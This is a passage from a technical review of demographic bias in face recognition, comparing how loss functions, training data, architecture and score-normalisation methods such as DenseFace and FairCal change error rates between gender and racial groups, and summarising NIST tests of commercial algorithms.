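When women and men had the same concentration, the module hardly changed the balance of errors between them. Raising men's concentration from 15 to 25 multiplied the FMR ratio by almost five and lowered the FNMR ratio, as expected from the two forces. Every run used the same frozen model, training images and module design, so this is unusually direct evidence that a loss can shift errors between groups.

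The pattern reverses above 25. One plausible reason is that most men's images already satisfy the loss at such high settings, so training does little more to separate men from each other. Conti and colleagues suggest instead that men's clusters become so tight that women have more room to spread out.

Their explanation assumes that a higher concentration tightens a group's clusters. But in the unmodified model, the spread of images around each person's centre differed between women and men, and the two distributions aligned when the concentration was set to 20 for women and 25 for men. If women's clusters were looser to begin with, as their higher FNMR suggests, the lower concentration tightened them relative to men's.

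### Three settings on LFW

Conti and colleagues define two measures, named after the false acceptance and false rejection rates:

- **BFAR:** the error ratio between women and men for false matches
- **BFRR:** the same ratio for false non-matches

Both use the threshold at which the higher of the men's and women's FMRs equals a chosen level. A threshold based on the overall FMR would depend on how many women the test set contains.

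The researchers used the IJB-C results to choose three settings: EM-FAR for a low BFAR, EM-FRR for a low BFRR, and EM-C for a compromise between the two. They then tested these settings on LFW, an older set of about 13,000 web photographs, using every possible same-sex pair. The table gives results for a 50-layer ArcFace model at an FMR of 1 in 10,000. PASS-g is an earlier method that tries to remove gender information from embeddings. The last column is the level divided by BFAR.

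| Model | κ, men / women | BFAR | BFRR | Overall FNMR | Lower of the two FMRs, per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | – | 4.72 | 10.27 | 0.078% | 21 |
| EM-FAR | 15 / 20 | 2.11 | 11.22 | 0.151% | 47 |
| EM-FRR | 25 / 20 | 33.65 | 5.89 | 0.100% | 3 |
| EM-C | 45 / 30 | 2.44 | 9.18 | 0.164% | 41 |
| PASS-g | – | 6.51 | 4.54 | 0.315% | 15 |

The threshold rule fixes the higher of the two sexes' false match rates at 100 per million comparisons, so BFAR can fall only if the other sex's rate rises. EM-FAR raised the rate for men from 21 to 47 per million and nearly doubled the overall FNMR. Because BFRR also rose, women probably had about twice as many false non-matches as before. If the overall FMR were fixed instead, lowering BFAR would shift some false matches from women to men.

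EM-FRR's BFAR of 33.65 is less alarming than it looks, because at this threshold it comes entirely from a drop in false matches for the better-served sex, from 21 to 3 per million.

Only EM-C lowered both BFAR and BFRR, and its improvement in BFRR is doubtful. LFW has 232,000 mated pairs of men but only 9,800 of women. At ArcFace's error rates, the women's pairs would produce roughly 60 false non-matches, too few to distinguish a BFRR of 9.18 from one of 10.27. At an FMR of 1 in 1,000, EM-C lowered BFAR from 1.81 to 1.20 but raised BFRR from 4.17 to 5.15.

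Conti and colleagues repeated the test with four sizes of ArcFace network and three smaller models trained with other losses. They used two test sets and two thresholds, for a total of 28 comparisons with an unmodified model. EM-FAR lowered BFAR in all 28 and raised BFRR in 26. EM-FRR lowered BFRR and raised BFAR in all 28. The direction of the trade-off is therefore well established for gender.

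EM-C lowered both ratios in 9 of 14 comparisons on IJB-C but only 4 of 14 on LFW. LFW is the better test, because the settings came from IJB-C. Even on IJB-C, making errors more equal could increase them overall. With the 100-layer ArcFace model at an FMR of 1 in 1,000, EM-C raised the overall FNMR from 2.68% to 3.53% and left BFRR about the same, so both sexes probably had more false non-matches. In *Mitigating Bias in Facial Recognition Systems*, Conti and Clémençon (2025) propose correcting a finished model with a different loss, which acts on scores based on each person's centre.

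### Sensitive Loss

*SensitiveLoss* also describes a trainable layer for a frozen model, but this layer has no nonlinear step and learns from triplets, each with two images of one person and one of somebody else. The loss, called Sensitive Loss, penalises the layer unless the first image of the person is closer to the second than to the stranger's image by a set margin.

Each training batch has 300 people, split equally among the demographic groups. In the restricted version, all three images in a triplet come from the same group. Training uses only triplets in which the image of a different person is further from the first image than the matching image is, but by less than the margin. Groups that the model separates poorly tend to supply more of these triplets, so they influence training more.

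The table shows results for the restricted version on DiveFace, which has six groups defined by gender and ethnicity. Equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where FMR and FNMR are the same.

| Frozen model | Mean equal error rate | Standard deviation | Worst group | Best group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-Face | 2.24% → 1.67% | 0.51 → 0.20 | 3.15% → 1.97% | 1.62% → 1.42% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.98% → 0.84% | 0.28 → 0.21 | 1.41% → 1.22% | 0.63% → 0.61% |
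| ArcFace | 1.22% → 1.10% | 0.39 → 0.41 | 1.98% → 1.88% | 0.79% → 0.65% |

The two older models performed more equally across groups, partly because they got worse on Caucasian faces. ResNet-50's error rate for Caucasian men rose from 0.63% to 0.90%. ArcFace improved slightly for every group, but its error ratio rose from 2.5 to 2.9.

The paper attributes ArcFace's small gain to its shorter embeddings, which have 512 numbers against VGG-Face's 4,096, and to training that had already optimised them well. But Conti and colleagues changed ArcFace's errors substantially using a module with a nonlinear step, which lets it rearrange the embeddings. Differences in training data could also explain the result, since ArcFace was trained on a different dataset from the other two models. Each group's equal error rate is measured at its own threshold, so the table doesn't show how much the groups' error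 rates would differ at a shared threshold.

### Correcting scores cluster by cluster

An operator who replaces a model's embeddings must recompute the stored embedding of everyone enrolled. A new network needs the original photographs for this, whereas the Ethical Module and Sensitive Loss can work from the stored embeddings. A score correction leaves the stored data unchanged.

Terhörst, Kolf and colleagues (2020), in *Post-comparison mitigation of demographic bias in face recognition using fair score normalization*, correct scores without group labels:

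1. Sort the training embeddings into 100 clusters of similar faces.
2. For each cluster, find the local threshold that gives an FMR of 1 in 1,000 for pairs with at least one image in it. Find a global threshold for the whole training set too.
3. For a new pair, look up the local thresholds t₁ and t₂ of the clusters that its two images belong to.
4. Subtract the average difference between the local thresholds and the global threshold t:

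new score = score − ½·( (t₁ − t) + (t₂ − t) )

Suppose photos of two strangers score 0.34, the global threshold is 0.32, and both photos belong to clusters with a local threshold of 0.36. Their new score is 0.30, so the system no longer falsely matches them. But two photos of the same person from those clusters that scored 0.34 also drop to 0.30, and the system now rejects the match.

Terhörst and colleagues tested two older models, FaceNet and VGGFace. With FaceNet on Adience, which contains everyday photographs, the FNMR fell from 51% to 26% for men and from 38% to 28% for women. On ColorFeret, which contains photographs taken under controlled conditions, it fell from 31.8% to 25.5% for Asian faces but rose from 10.9% to 12.8% for White faces. The standard deviation across groups fell in 15 of 16 comparisons, but not every fall means much. With FaceNet on MORPH, the standard deviation across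 ethnic groups fell by 20%, almost entirely because the FNMR dropped from 100% to 80% for Asian faces, which make up only 0.4% of the images.

FairCal, which Salvador and colleagues proposed in 2021, also starts from clusters. For each cluster, it learns a separate function that converts a similarity score into the probability that two images show the same person. For a new pair, it applies the functions for both images' clusters and combines the results into one probability. The system then applies a single threshold to that probability. Salvador and colleagues report higher accuracy and smaller gaps in FMR between ethnic groups.

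*[Re] On the Reproducibility of “FairCal”* independently repeated the work using RFW and BFW. Most of its results fell within one standard deviation of the originals and showed similar trends. It couldn't match them exactly because Salvador and colleagues had not described how they prepared the images.

Linghu, de Freitas Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Score Normalization for Demographic Fairness in Face Recognition*, show why correcting false matches alone can fail. Their simplest method resembles Geradts's cohort normalisation, but takes the mean and standard deviation from non-mated pairs within a person's demographic group. This made non-mated scores more similar across groups but widened the differences in mated scores. They then fitted corrections to both mated and non-mated pairs, and report that their methods generally made five recent networks fairer without reducing accuracy,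 but these methods need the enrolled person's group label.

### DenseFace

DenseFace, from September 2026, adjusts a score according to how crowded the space around each face is. Bultygov, Seliutin and colleagues (2026), in *DenseFace*, found that the spread of each person's own images was similar in all four racial groups. What differed was the distance between people, with non-Caucasian faces and women's faces lying in denser regions. This agrees with Wang and Deng's finding that non-Caucasian people had closer lookalikes. The method works as follows:

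1. Choose 54,000 reference people, balanced by race and gender, and average each one's embeddings.
2. For a new image, find the 128 nearest reference people.
3. Subtract 60 degrees from each angle between these neighbours. They lie almost at right angles to each other, and Bultygov and colleagues found that densities calculated from the original angles barely differed between images.
4. Calculate the length r of the neighbours' average embedding from the reduced angles, and convert it to a density κ with the formula that KappaFace uses for a person's own images.
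5. Score the pair a and b by how likely two von Mises-Fisher distributions, centred on the images, are to describe the same face:

score = log C(κₐ) + log C(κᵦ) − log C( |κₐ·a + κᵦ·b| )

A small difference in crowding affects the score. If the neighbours are 89 degrees apart on average instead of 90, the density rises from about 3,600 to about 3,800. Two images with the higher density need a cosine similarity of about 0.34 to score the same as two images with the lower density at 0.30.

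The table shows each group's FMR per 1,000 comparisons before and after the correction. A single threshold gives Caucasians an FMR of 1 in 1,000 in every case. RB-WebFace is a second test set with the same four groups.

| Model and training set | Test set | African | Asian | Indian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaFace, 100 layers, WebFace12M | RFW | 6.66 → 1.71 | 4.77 → 1.19 | 5.44 → 1.36 |
| AdaFace, 50 layers, WebFace4M | RFW | 7.67 → 1.10 | 5.84 → 0.63 | 5.62 → 0.73 |
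| CosFace, 50 layers, Glint360K | RFW | 8.82 → 0.91 | 7.69 → 0.43 | 5.96 → 0.62 |
| CosFace, 50 layers, Balancedface | RFW | 6.15 → 1.43 | 1.66 → 0.88 | 4.01 → 1.03 |
| AdaFace, 50 layers, MS1MV2 | RB-WebFace | 2.69 → 0.80 | 5.16 → 2.38 | 4.50 → 1.73 |

The correction greatly reduced the differences in every row, but it sometimes overcorrected. With the CosFace model trained on Glint360K, Caucasians had 2.3 times the FMR of Asians after the correction.

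These results depend heavily on the number of neighbours. For that CosFace model, the African FMR is 0.39 per 1,000 with 64 neighbours and 1.88 with 256. Bultygov and colleagues compared neighbour counts on RFW, so the near-equality there may partly reflect tuning. RB-WebFace may be a better guide to new data, and there the Asian FMR with AdaFace was still more than twice the Caucasian FMR.

The method also still depends on group labels. It needs no label for a new face, but its reference set was balanced using automatic classifiers, and that balance produced most of the improvement. In a simplified version of the method with the CosFace model, balancing the reference set cut the African FMR from 8.02 to 0.82.

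Bultygov and colleagues don't report each group's FNMR at the shared threshold. With the largest AdaFace model, any rise in FNMR must be small, because no group's FNMR exceeds 0.7% even when its own FMR is 1 in 1,000. When all groups were mixed and the overall FMR was 1 in a million, DenseFace lowered this model's FNMR from 5.3% to 4.7%.

Bultygov and colleagues also rebuilt two rival methods for the same model. EM-FAR left the African FMR at 6.56, and the simplest method from Linghu and colleagues lowered it to 4.03, compared with 1.71 for DenseFace. The EM-FAR result is weak evidence about the Ethical Module in general, since that setting was designed to balance women and men.

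Searching for neighbours makes processing an image almost six times slower. A small network that predicts the density directly adds less than 2% to the processing time. For the largest AdaFace model on RFW, this network brought all three FMRs closer to 1.

### Whether the cause matters if the decisions change

Conti and colleagues object that score corrections "do not solve the source of the problem", which they locate in the embeddings. One possible reply is that people experience only a system's decisions. If two systems accept and refuse the same travellers at a passport gate, the arrangement of their embeddings makes no difference to those travellers.

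This reply is largely right for one-to-one checks. The Ethical Module also leaves the original network unchanged. The check uses only the cosine between two transformed embeddings, so the module amounts to a new way of scoring pairs of ArcFace's original embeddings. It can't restore facial detail that ArcFace has discarded.

The objection is stronger when one group's mated and non-mated scores overlap more than another's. For pairs within a group, a correction that treats all members alike works like a separate threshold for that group, so it can reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other. Reducing both requires telling similar people apart more reliably. Corrections based on clusters or local density can do this to some extent, because they treat members of a group differently. In DenseFace the gain was slight. At an FMR of 1 in 10,000 within each group, the largest AdaFace model's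 FNMR fell from 1.05% to 0.97% for Africans and rose from 2.02% to 2.08% for Asians.

All three settings of the Ethical Module raised the overall FNMR in the LFW test above, so the module has not yet produced a more accurate model, although changing the embeddings could in principle achieve more.

The difference also matters for investigative searches that return a fixed number of candidates. If a correction depends only on the probe and shifts every candidate's score equally, the search returns the same people in the same order. Fair score normalisation and DenseFace also depend on each enrolled face, so they could change the list, but both were tested only on one-to-one comparisons.

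## Experiments that vary the loss together with data and architecture

Conti and colleagues changed only the loss, keeping the network and training images fixed, and this shifted errors between women and men. Developers also choose the training images and the architecture (the type and arrangement of the network's layers). An experiment has to vary the loss, the images and the architecture together to show how much of a group difference comes from the loss.

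The most familiar explanation for differences in error rates between demographic groups is the training data. A network learns to separate the kinds of faces it trains on, and many datasets contain more men than women and more Caucasian faces than others. According to *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023), some authors assume that systems built on skewed data are "bound to produce biased models". The strongest form of this argument also considers the quality of the data, since one group's photographs can be blurrier or more often mislabelled.

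Dooley, Dickerson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Bias Mitigation*, argue instead that bias is inherent in architectures. They cite earlier work in which untrained networks with random weights showed the same biases as trained ones. If so, neither the training photographs nor the loss can be the original cause, but the test photographs could be. If one group's test images resemble each other in lighting or background, even an untrained network will confuse those people more often.

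The loss could contribute to differences in errors between demographic groups because it defines which arrangement of face embeddings counts as good. It may also control how strongly an imbalance in the data affects those errors. If so, the differences could not be divided into one part caused by the loss and another caused by the data.

### Gender balance crossed with three losses

Albiero, Krishnapriya and colleagues (2020), in *Analysis of Gender Inequality In Face Recognition Accuracy*, found that pairs of photographs of two different women scored higher than pairs of two different men, while pairs of the same woman scored lower than pairs of the same man. The difference in accuracy persisted among photographs with neutral expressions, heads held level or uncovered foreheads, and after training on equal numbers of women and men.

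In *How Does Gender Balance In Training Data Affect Face Recognition Accuracy?*, Albiero, Zhang and Bowyer (2020) trained a ResNet-50 42 times, once for each combination of three losses, two training collections and seven mixes of women and men. The losses were softmax, a triplet loss, and a combined margin loss that uses the term cos(θ + 0.3) − 0.2 to apply both ArcFace's and CosFace's kinds of margin. Five of the mixes matched one another in number of people and number of images, and ranged from only women to only men.

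The experiments paired every loss with every gender mix in the training data, so the results can separate the effect of the loss from the effect of gender balance, at least for one network. The table gives FNMRs in percent for Caucasian faces in MORPH, at an FMR of 1 in 100,000, after training on 22,499 people from MS1MV2. The ratio is the women's FNMR divided by the men's.

| Women in training set | Softmax: women | Softmax: men | Ratio | Margin: women | Margin: men | Ratio |
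|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9.48 | 23.15 | 0.41 | 2.29 | 9.09 | 0.25 |
| 75% | 10.59 | 6.92 | 1.5 | 2.43 | 1.41 | 1.7 |
| 50% | 11.26 | 5.49 | 2.1 | 2.55 | 0.76 | 3.4 |
| 25% | 13.66 | 4.79 | 2.9 | 3.49 | 0.79 | 4.4 |
| 0% | 18.53 | 3.91 | 4.7 | 5.06 | 0.50 | 10.1 |

The mix of men and women in the training set had a larger effect than the loss on the ratio of error rates between the sexes. Under softmax, replacing all the women in the training set with men raised the ratio more than tenfold, while switching to the margin loss never changed it by much more than a factor of two. The loss had the larger effect on the error rates themselves. In every mix, switching to the margin loss cut women's FNMR by about three quarters and narrowed the gap between the sexes.

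But the margin also moved the ratio further from 1 in every row. Men's FNMR fell by 80% to 87% when the training set included men, but by only 61% when it did not. For African-American faces in MORPH, the ratio moved further from 1 in four of the five mixes. This suggests a margin amplifies whatever imbalance the data create, as in Gwilliam and colleagues' experiments, where ArcFace helped the training group most. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the consistent direction of the change is better evidence than any one ratio.

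With the margin loss and MS1MV2, a training set that was 75% female gave the smallest difference in accuracy between women and men on all four groups of test images. Across all losses and training collections, training sets that were half female gave men higher accuracy in 22 of 24 comparisons. Albiero and colleagues appear to set a separate threshold for each sex. Under a shared threshold, women would have fewer false non-matches than their table suggests but more false matches.

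The benefit of a margin also depended on the photographs. On IJB-B, a difficult set of celebrity images and video frames, switching from softmax to the margin loss when training on all of MS1MV2 cut men's FNMR from 60.5% to 47.6%, but women's only from 76.7% to 74.3%. This widened the gap from 16 to 27 percentage points. When Albiero and colleagues trained on VGGFace2, another web collection, the margin loss matched only 0.01% of mated pairs on IJB-B, while softmax matched 22% of men's pairs and 15% of women's.

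A margin model trained on a part of MS1MV2 with as few people as VGGFace2 matched 42% of men's pairs and 21% of women's, so the result was not due to VGGFace2 having far fewer people than the full MS1MV2. Albiero and colleagues suspect mislabelled training images, because a margin loss strongly separates two identities even when they are really the same person. Blurred and turned faces in the test set worsened the result by giving some pairs of strangers very high scores, which raised the threshold.

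### Racial balance under softmax and ArcFace

In the single-group experiments by Gwilliam and colleagues, ArcFace's accuracy on African faces ranged from 58.6% to 85.5%, depending on which group it was trained on. When the training faces were African, switching between four losses changed accuracy on African faces by at most 12 points. They conclude that data is "clearly the determining factor". But training on a single group is about the most extreme change of data possible, whereas all four losses are ordinary choices, so the comparison favours data.

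Their second experiment is closer to the choices developers face. They built 89 training sets with different racial mixes, each with 5,000 people and 18 images per person, and trained one model with softmax and one with ArcFace on each set. The table shows results on RFW for an equal mix and for four mixes in which one group makes up 60% of the people and the other three split the rest equally. Gaps are in percentage points.

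| Training mix | Softmax: error gap | Softmax: error ratio | ArcFace: error gap | ArcFace: error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 8.9 | 1.37 | 9.0 | 1.47 |
| 60% African | 7.0 | 1.29 | 8.7 | 1.45 |
| 60% Asian | 7.9 | 1.30 | 8.2 | 1.36 |
| 60% Indian | 7.5 | 1.29 | 7.9 | 1.36 |
| 60% Caucasian | 11.6 | 1.51 | 11.7 | 1.66 |

ArcFace raised the ratio in all five mixes, by 0.06 to 0.16, and widened every gap, though usually only slightly. Changing the mix moved the ratio by up to 0.23 under softmax and 0.31 under ArcFace. By this measure, the mix mattered about twice as much as the loss. These models misjudge between a fifth and a third of all pairs, so the relative effects of mix and loss may differ in an accurate system.

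Caucasian faces had the lowest error rate in all ten models, even when 60% of the training identities were Asian, so under-representation can't explain the difference. The RFW pairs for Caucasian faces may be easier, or Caucasian faces may vary more in the features these networks use. Gwilliam and colleagues found that Caucasian embeddings were the most spread out. This fits the second explanation, but more varied photographs could also produce that spread.

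Chance probably explains much of this experiment's best-known result, that a slightly skewed training set was fairer than a balanced one. With 30% African faces and 23.3% from each other group, ArcFace's variance between groups was 8.2, compared with 13.5 for equal shares, and average accuracy hardly changed. But 8.2 was the lowest variance among 23 nearly balanced mixes, which ranged from 8.2 to 14.3 under ArcFace with no clear pattern. Under softmax, the same shift left the variance almost unchanged, at 11.0 instead of 10.9. The evidence is better for a larger shift to 60% African faces, where the variance was about a third lower than with equal shares under both losses.

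Counting people also leaves out how many images each person has. Gwilliam and colleagues enlarged one group's training data either by adding images of people already in the set or by adding the same number of images of new people. Adding images of people already in the set improved accuracy more in all but one combination of training and test group.

### 355 runs with 29 architectures

Dooley and colleagues also varied the network, which neither of these experiments did. They trained 29 architectures, including ResNets, small networks for phones and vision transformers, between 9 and 13 times each, for a total of 355 runs. Each architecture's runs used different combinations of loss, optimiser (the procedure that updates the network's weights) and learning rate (the size of each update). The training images came from gender-balanced parts of VGGFace2 and CelebA, a collection of celebrity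 photographs. The losses were ArcFace, CosFace and MagFace, which all have margins, so the runs can be used to compare margins but not to measure the effect of adding one.

The main fairness measure is rank disparity. For each test image, the researchers count how many images of other people lie closer to it than the nearest image of the same person. This count is the image's rank, and a rank of 0 means that the closest image shows the right person. Rank disparity is the absolute difference between the average rank of men's images and that of women's:

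rank disparity = | mean rank of men − mean rank of women |

If men's images have an average rank of 0.5 and women's images 2.5, the rank disparity is 2. The measure suits searches that return the closest candidates, because it needs no threshold. But a few images with very high ranks can dominate the average, and the absolute value doesn't show which sex the model serves worse. Like an error gap, rank disparity also tends to shrink when a model makes fewer errors of every kind.

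Even so, accuracy was a poor guide to rank disparity. Among models with error rates below 30%, the correlation between error and disparity was 0.113 on CelebA and 0.291 on VGGFace2. Squared, these correlations mean that differences in error account for only about 1% and 8% of the variation in disparity. The relationship was stronger among the best models on VGGFace2, where those with very low error also had low disparity, but this was not true on CelebA.

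The best loss differed between architectures when Dooley and colleagues looked for Pareto-optimal models, meaning those that no other model beats on both error and disparity. On CelebA, the best results for Xception65 came from ArcFace, while those for Inception-ResNet came from MagFace and CosFace. Each network may need a different loss, or the three losses may be equally good and the results may differ by chance.

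Repeated runs would help to distinguish these possibilities. Dooley and colleagues retrained only their best models, using three seeds (numbers that fix the random choices in training, such as the network's starting weights). Some architectures, including VoVNet and DenseNet, had very large standard errors across seeds. A difference between two losses means little unless it is larger than the difference between two seeds, and most of the 355 runs were not repeated.

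### What the runs reveal about the loss alone

Dooley and colleagues do not average their results by loss, so the paper gives no overall estimate of the loss function's effect. Their code repository, *FR NAS*, includes data files with the results of their training and testing runs, which may let readers compare pairs of runs that differ only in the loss.

The paper does contain a few individual comparisons. It reports results for Dual Path Networks (DPN), the most accurate architecture on both datasets, trained on CelebA with CosFace and with MagFace. On AgeDB, a set of faces at different ages, MagFace had higher accuracy (68.2% against 65.6%) but a larger difference between age groups (31.3 points against 27.2). The table does not give the optimiser for either model, so the loss may not be the only difference between them.

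The optimiser can matter more than this. On AgeDB, a DPN model trained on VGGFace2 scored 71.9% with SGD and 61.3% with AdamW. The differences between age groups were almost the same, at 22.5 and 21.1 points.

Another pair of models, one trained with CosFace and the other with MagFace, shares both the architecture and the SGD optimiser. Dooley and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict gender from each network's last layer. It was right for 90.7% of images with CosFace and 86.0% with MagFace. The order reversed when the classifier used the layer before, with 93.8% for CosFace and 95.5% for MagFace. The presence of gender information in an embedding also does not show whether errors are unequal.

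### Searching for a fairer architecture

Dooley and colleagues then used an automated search to design new networks. The search started from DPN and chose each of the three operations in DPN's repeating block from nine options, which gives 729 possible blocks. It also chose the loss, optimiser and learning rate. The search program, SMAC, trained candidates briefly, trained the promising ones for longer, and used the results to propose new candidates with low error and low rank disparity.

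This produced three new models for CelebA and one for VGGFace2. The researchers compared them with existing architectures. They also retrained both kinds with group-specific margins, as Wang and Deng had done, but here the groups were presumably women and men, since those are the groups labelled in the training data. The table shows how results changed when group-specific margins replaced ordinary ones. "SMAC" marks the new models.

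| Training set | Model | Error | Rank disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGGFace2 | SMAC_301 | 3.66% → 4.14% | 0.23 → 0.25 |
| VGGFace2 | DPN | 3.56% → 6.06% | 0.27 → 0.36 |
| VGGFace2 | ReXNet | 4.09% → 5.47% | 0.27 → 0.26 |
| VGGFace2 | Swin | 5.47% → 5.23% | 0.38 → 0.25 |
| CelebA | SMAC_000 | 3.25% → 3.45% | 2.18 → 2.28 |
| CelebA | SMAC_010 | 4.14% → 4.50% | 2.27 → 2.50 |
| CelebA | SMAC_680 | 3.22% → 3.80% | 1.96 → 4.16 |
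| CelebA | ArcFace | 11.30% → 9.90% | 4.60 → 5.60 |

This is the paper's most direct evidence about the effect of changing the loss while keeping the same network. Group-specific margins raised rank disparity in six of the eight models and lowered it clearly in only one, Swin, a vision transformer. Both training sets were already balanced by gender, so the margins may have had little imbalance to correct.

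On CelebA, the new models had much lower error and disparity than the ArcFace baseline. However, the baseline's error is 11.30% in the table but 4.35% in the text, and the lower figure would make the advantage in accuracy much smaller. On VGGFace2, DPN's error is 3.56% in one table and 3.98% in others. If the lower figure is right, the new model is slightly less accurate than DPN and is better only on disparity.

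The improvement on VGGFace2 also looks smaller in relative terms. Dooley and colleagues calculated the proportion by which men's error rate differs from women's. It was 0.58 for the new model, 0.65 for DPN and 0.60 for both ReXNet and Swin.

One new CelebA model reached a rank disparity of 0.03 when combined with a method that deliberately mislabels some training images of the better-served group, but error rose from 3.25% to 5.20%. The same method raised the disparity of the other two new CelebA models from about 2 to between 4.5 and 5.5, so the 0.03 may have been luck.

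The search doesn't establish that bias lies in the architecture itself, because it selected the loss and training settings along with the network, and it favoured CosFace. Isolating the architecture would require training an ordinary DPN with the loss, optimiser and learning rate that the search selected, using several seeds. The results for the 29 architectures do support a weaker version of the claim, since networks with similar accuracy and the same training photographs differed widely in rank disparity.

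### A test set can reverse the direction

All these experiments rely on test photographs, and those photographs can determine which group appears to be served worse. Jaiswal, Basu and colleagues (2025) studied this effect in *Exploring Disparity-Accuracy Trade-offs in Face Recognition Systems* for gender prediction, in which a model labels a face as male or female. They combined ten models, four losses and seven datasets in 266 configurations. The models ranged from a small convolutional network to InstructBLIP, which includes a seven-billion-parameter language model.

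With the small network, accuracy on FARFace, a set of cricketers' photographs, was lower for women whatever the loss. On CelebSET, which contains Hollywood actors, it was lower for men. Although both sets have equal numbers of women and men, testing on only one would have led to the opposite conclusion from testing on only the other.

Gender prediction is a different task from matching, and the direction of its error gap between men and women is probably easier to reverse. Because there are only two possible answers, a model that leans toward "male" makes more errors on women and fewer on men. Raising a matcher's threshold, by contrast, lowers false matches for both sexes. A margin in gender prediction also separates two large classes rather than thousands of individuals, and Jaiswal and colleagues always added it to ordinary softmax training.

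The choice of loss had a clear effect in the small network, where the triplet loss usually gave the largest difference between women and men. It mattered less in the larger models, where no loss was consistently best. Jaiswal and colleagues suggest that larger models may be the key to reducing disparity, but their larger models had also been pretrained on far more images, so size and data changed together.

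They also retrained a network designed to be less biased. On CelebA, the difference between women and men fell from 6.8 to 0.8 percentage points with a combination of CosFace, ArcFace and triplet losses. The retraining used additional photographs, and the researchers selected the best loss for each test set after seeing the results, so the loss alone may account for little of the improvement.

### Language models that compare faces

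Some newer systems compare faces without a dedicated matcher. In *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs*, Öztürk, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2026) tested nine open models that accept both images and text. They showed each model two face images and asked it to rate, from 0 to 100, how likely the images were to show the same person. When a person had several images, they averaged the ratings over all pairs. They excluded one model because it gave only two different scores.

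These models have 2 to 8 billion parameters and are much weaker than dedicated matchers. The best, FaceLLM-8B, which its developers adapted to faces, had an equal error rate of 5.1% on a sample of IJB-C and 29.5% on RFW. On IJB-C, five of the eight remaining models had their highest error rate on Caucasian faces, the reverse of the usual finding for matchers. The differences were often small. FaceLLM-8B's rate was 5.5% for Caucasian faces and 4.7% for African ones, and the sample had only about 670 comparisons between African faces, so that difference could easily be chance.

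RFW, which has more pairs for every group, gave clearer results. African faces had the highest error rate in all eight models, and Asian faces had the lowest in seven. The table compares two of the models with Wang and Deng's ArcFace network trained on Globalface. Error rates are in percent, with a separate threshold for each group.

| System | Caucasian | Indian | Asian | African |
|---|---|---|---|---|
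| ArcFace, 34 layers | 2.63 | 4.32 | 5.45 | 6.13 |
| FaceLLM-8B | 27.87 | 29.13 | 21.23 | 35.25 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 34.57 | 34.13 | 24.40 | 39.63 |

Differences between groups were larger when all groups shared one threshold. At the threshold where FaceLLM-8B's overall FMR and FNMR were equal, the group with the highest FMR had a rate 4.8 times that of the group with the lowest. Öztürk and colleagues report a difference of 47.8 percentage points, which implies rates of about 61% and 13%. Ovis1.5 had nearly equal false match rates across groups, but only because its accuracy was close to chance for every group.

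The language models differ from the ArcFace network in data, architecture and training method, so the change in ranking can't be attributed to the absence of a margin-trained matcher. But it does show that whether RFW's Asian pairs are harder than its Caucasian pairs depends on the system. African faces had the highest error rate in all three rows, which could reflect harder test pairs or a shortage of African faces in the web images used to train both kinds of system.

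## NIST's tests of commercial algorithms

Researchers can retrain a model and change one thing each time, but border agencies and police forces mostly buy finished products. NIST tests prototypes of such products for free. A developer submits compiled software, and NIST runs it on government photographs that developers can't see. NIST then publishes the error rates under the developer's name.

### Comparing strangers of the same age, sex and origin

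For report 8280, published in December 2019, Grother and colleagues tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. These came from four US government collections: police mugshots, portraits from applications for immigration benefits, visa photographs, and pictures of travellers entering the country. The first three collections mostly meet photographic standards, but the border pictures often don't because there is little time to take them.

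Only the mugshots came with a record of race. For the other collections, the researchers used country of birth as a rough proxy and included only 24 countries with relatively little long-distance immigration. They compared 442,019 application portraits with 441,517 portraits of other people, which gave 195 billion non-mated pairs. The strictest comparison counts only pairs who share a country of birth, a sex and one of five age groups, which makes 240 groups. In a US Department of Homeland Security study that Grother and colleagues cite, pairing people by age, sex and race instead of at random raised the FMR about a hundredfold.

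Each algorithm uses one threshold for everybody. According to an annex to NIST's report, the threshold comes from a separate run on mugshots, where it gives a false match rate (FMR) of 0.00003, or about 1 in 33,000. That run paired people at random, so the FMR for strangers with similar demographics can easily be well above 0.00003.

NIST now keeps a running table with 50 groups, defined by five regions of birth, five age groups and two sexes. For each algorithm, the table lists the lowest and highest group FMR and the ratio between them, all measured on good frontal portraits. A companion table covers false non-matches between airport immigration pictures and portraits. It uses a stricter threshold, set for an overall FMR of 0.00001, so the two tables show each algorithm at different settings.

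### False matches in the 2019 and 2022 reports

NIST (2019) found that false match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false non-match rates usually differed by a factor of less than 3. On application portraits, people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia had the highest false match rates and Eastern Europeans the lowest. Women's rates were two to five times men's, a smaller difference than that between regions of origin. Children and elderly people also had more false matches, and women over 65 often had the highest rate. Among mugshots, American Indians had the most false matches.

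A number of algorithms developed in China were an exception, with low FMRs on East Asian faces, sometimes lower than on white faces. Grother and colleagues treat a developer's location as a stand-in for the faces in its training data, and consider the result potentially important for reducing differences by race and national origin. The result is consistent with the controlled experiments in which changing the mix of training faces changed the error ratio more than changing the loss did. The evidence is indirect, though, because NIST saw none of the training data, and developers in one country may share methods as well as photographs.

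Report 8429, from 2022, is largely about summarising such differences in a single number. *Summarizing Demographic Differentials* (Grother, 2022) presented these summaries as a target for developers to optimise. Verihubs, a company that sells identity checks, cites an extreme case from NIST's results. At one threshold, the false match rate (FMR) was 1 in 25,000 for Polish men aged 35 to 50 and about 1 in 35 for Nigerian women over 65, or about 700 times as high.

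False positive rates can also differ widely between groups in searches. Grother's 2022 talk included results for a Canon algorithm searching a gallery of 1.6 million. At a threshold that gave men aged 30 to 45 a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000 searches, the rate for another combination of age and sex was about 1 in 35.

In 2019 some developers, including Idemia, supplied search algorithms whose false positive rates did not detectably differ between groups. Grother and colleagues point out that a search algorithm has access to a gallery of enrolled faces, which a one-to-one check lacks. It could, for example, use the gallery to normalise scores, much as Geradts used a cohort. Equal rates in a search therefore don't show that the embeddings treat groups equally, or that the loss function made the rates equal.

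### Photo quality and displaced scores

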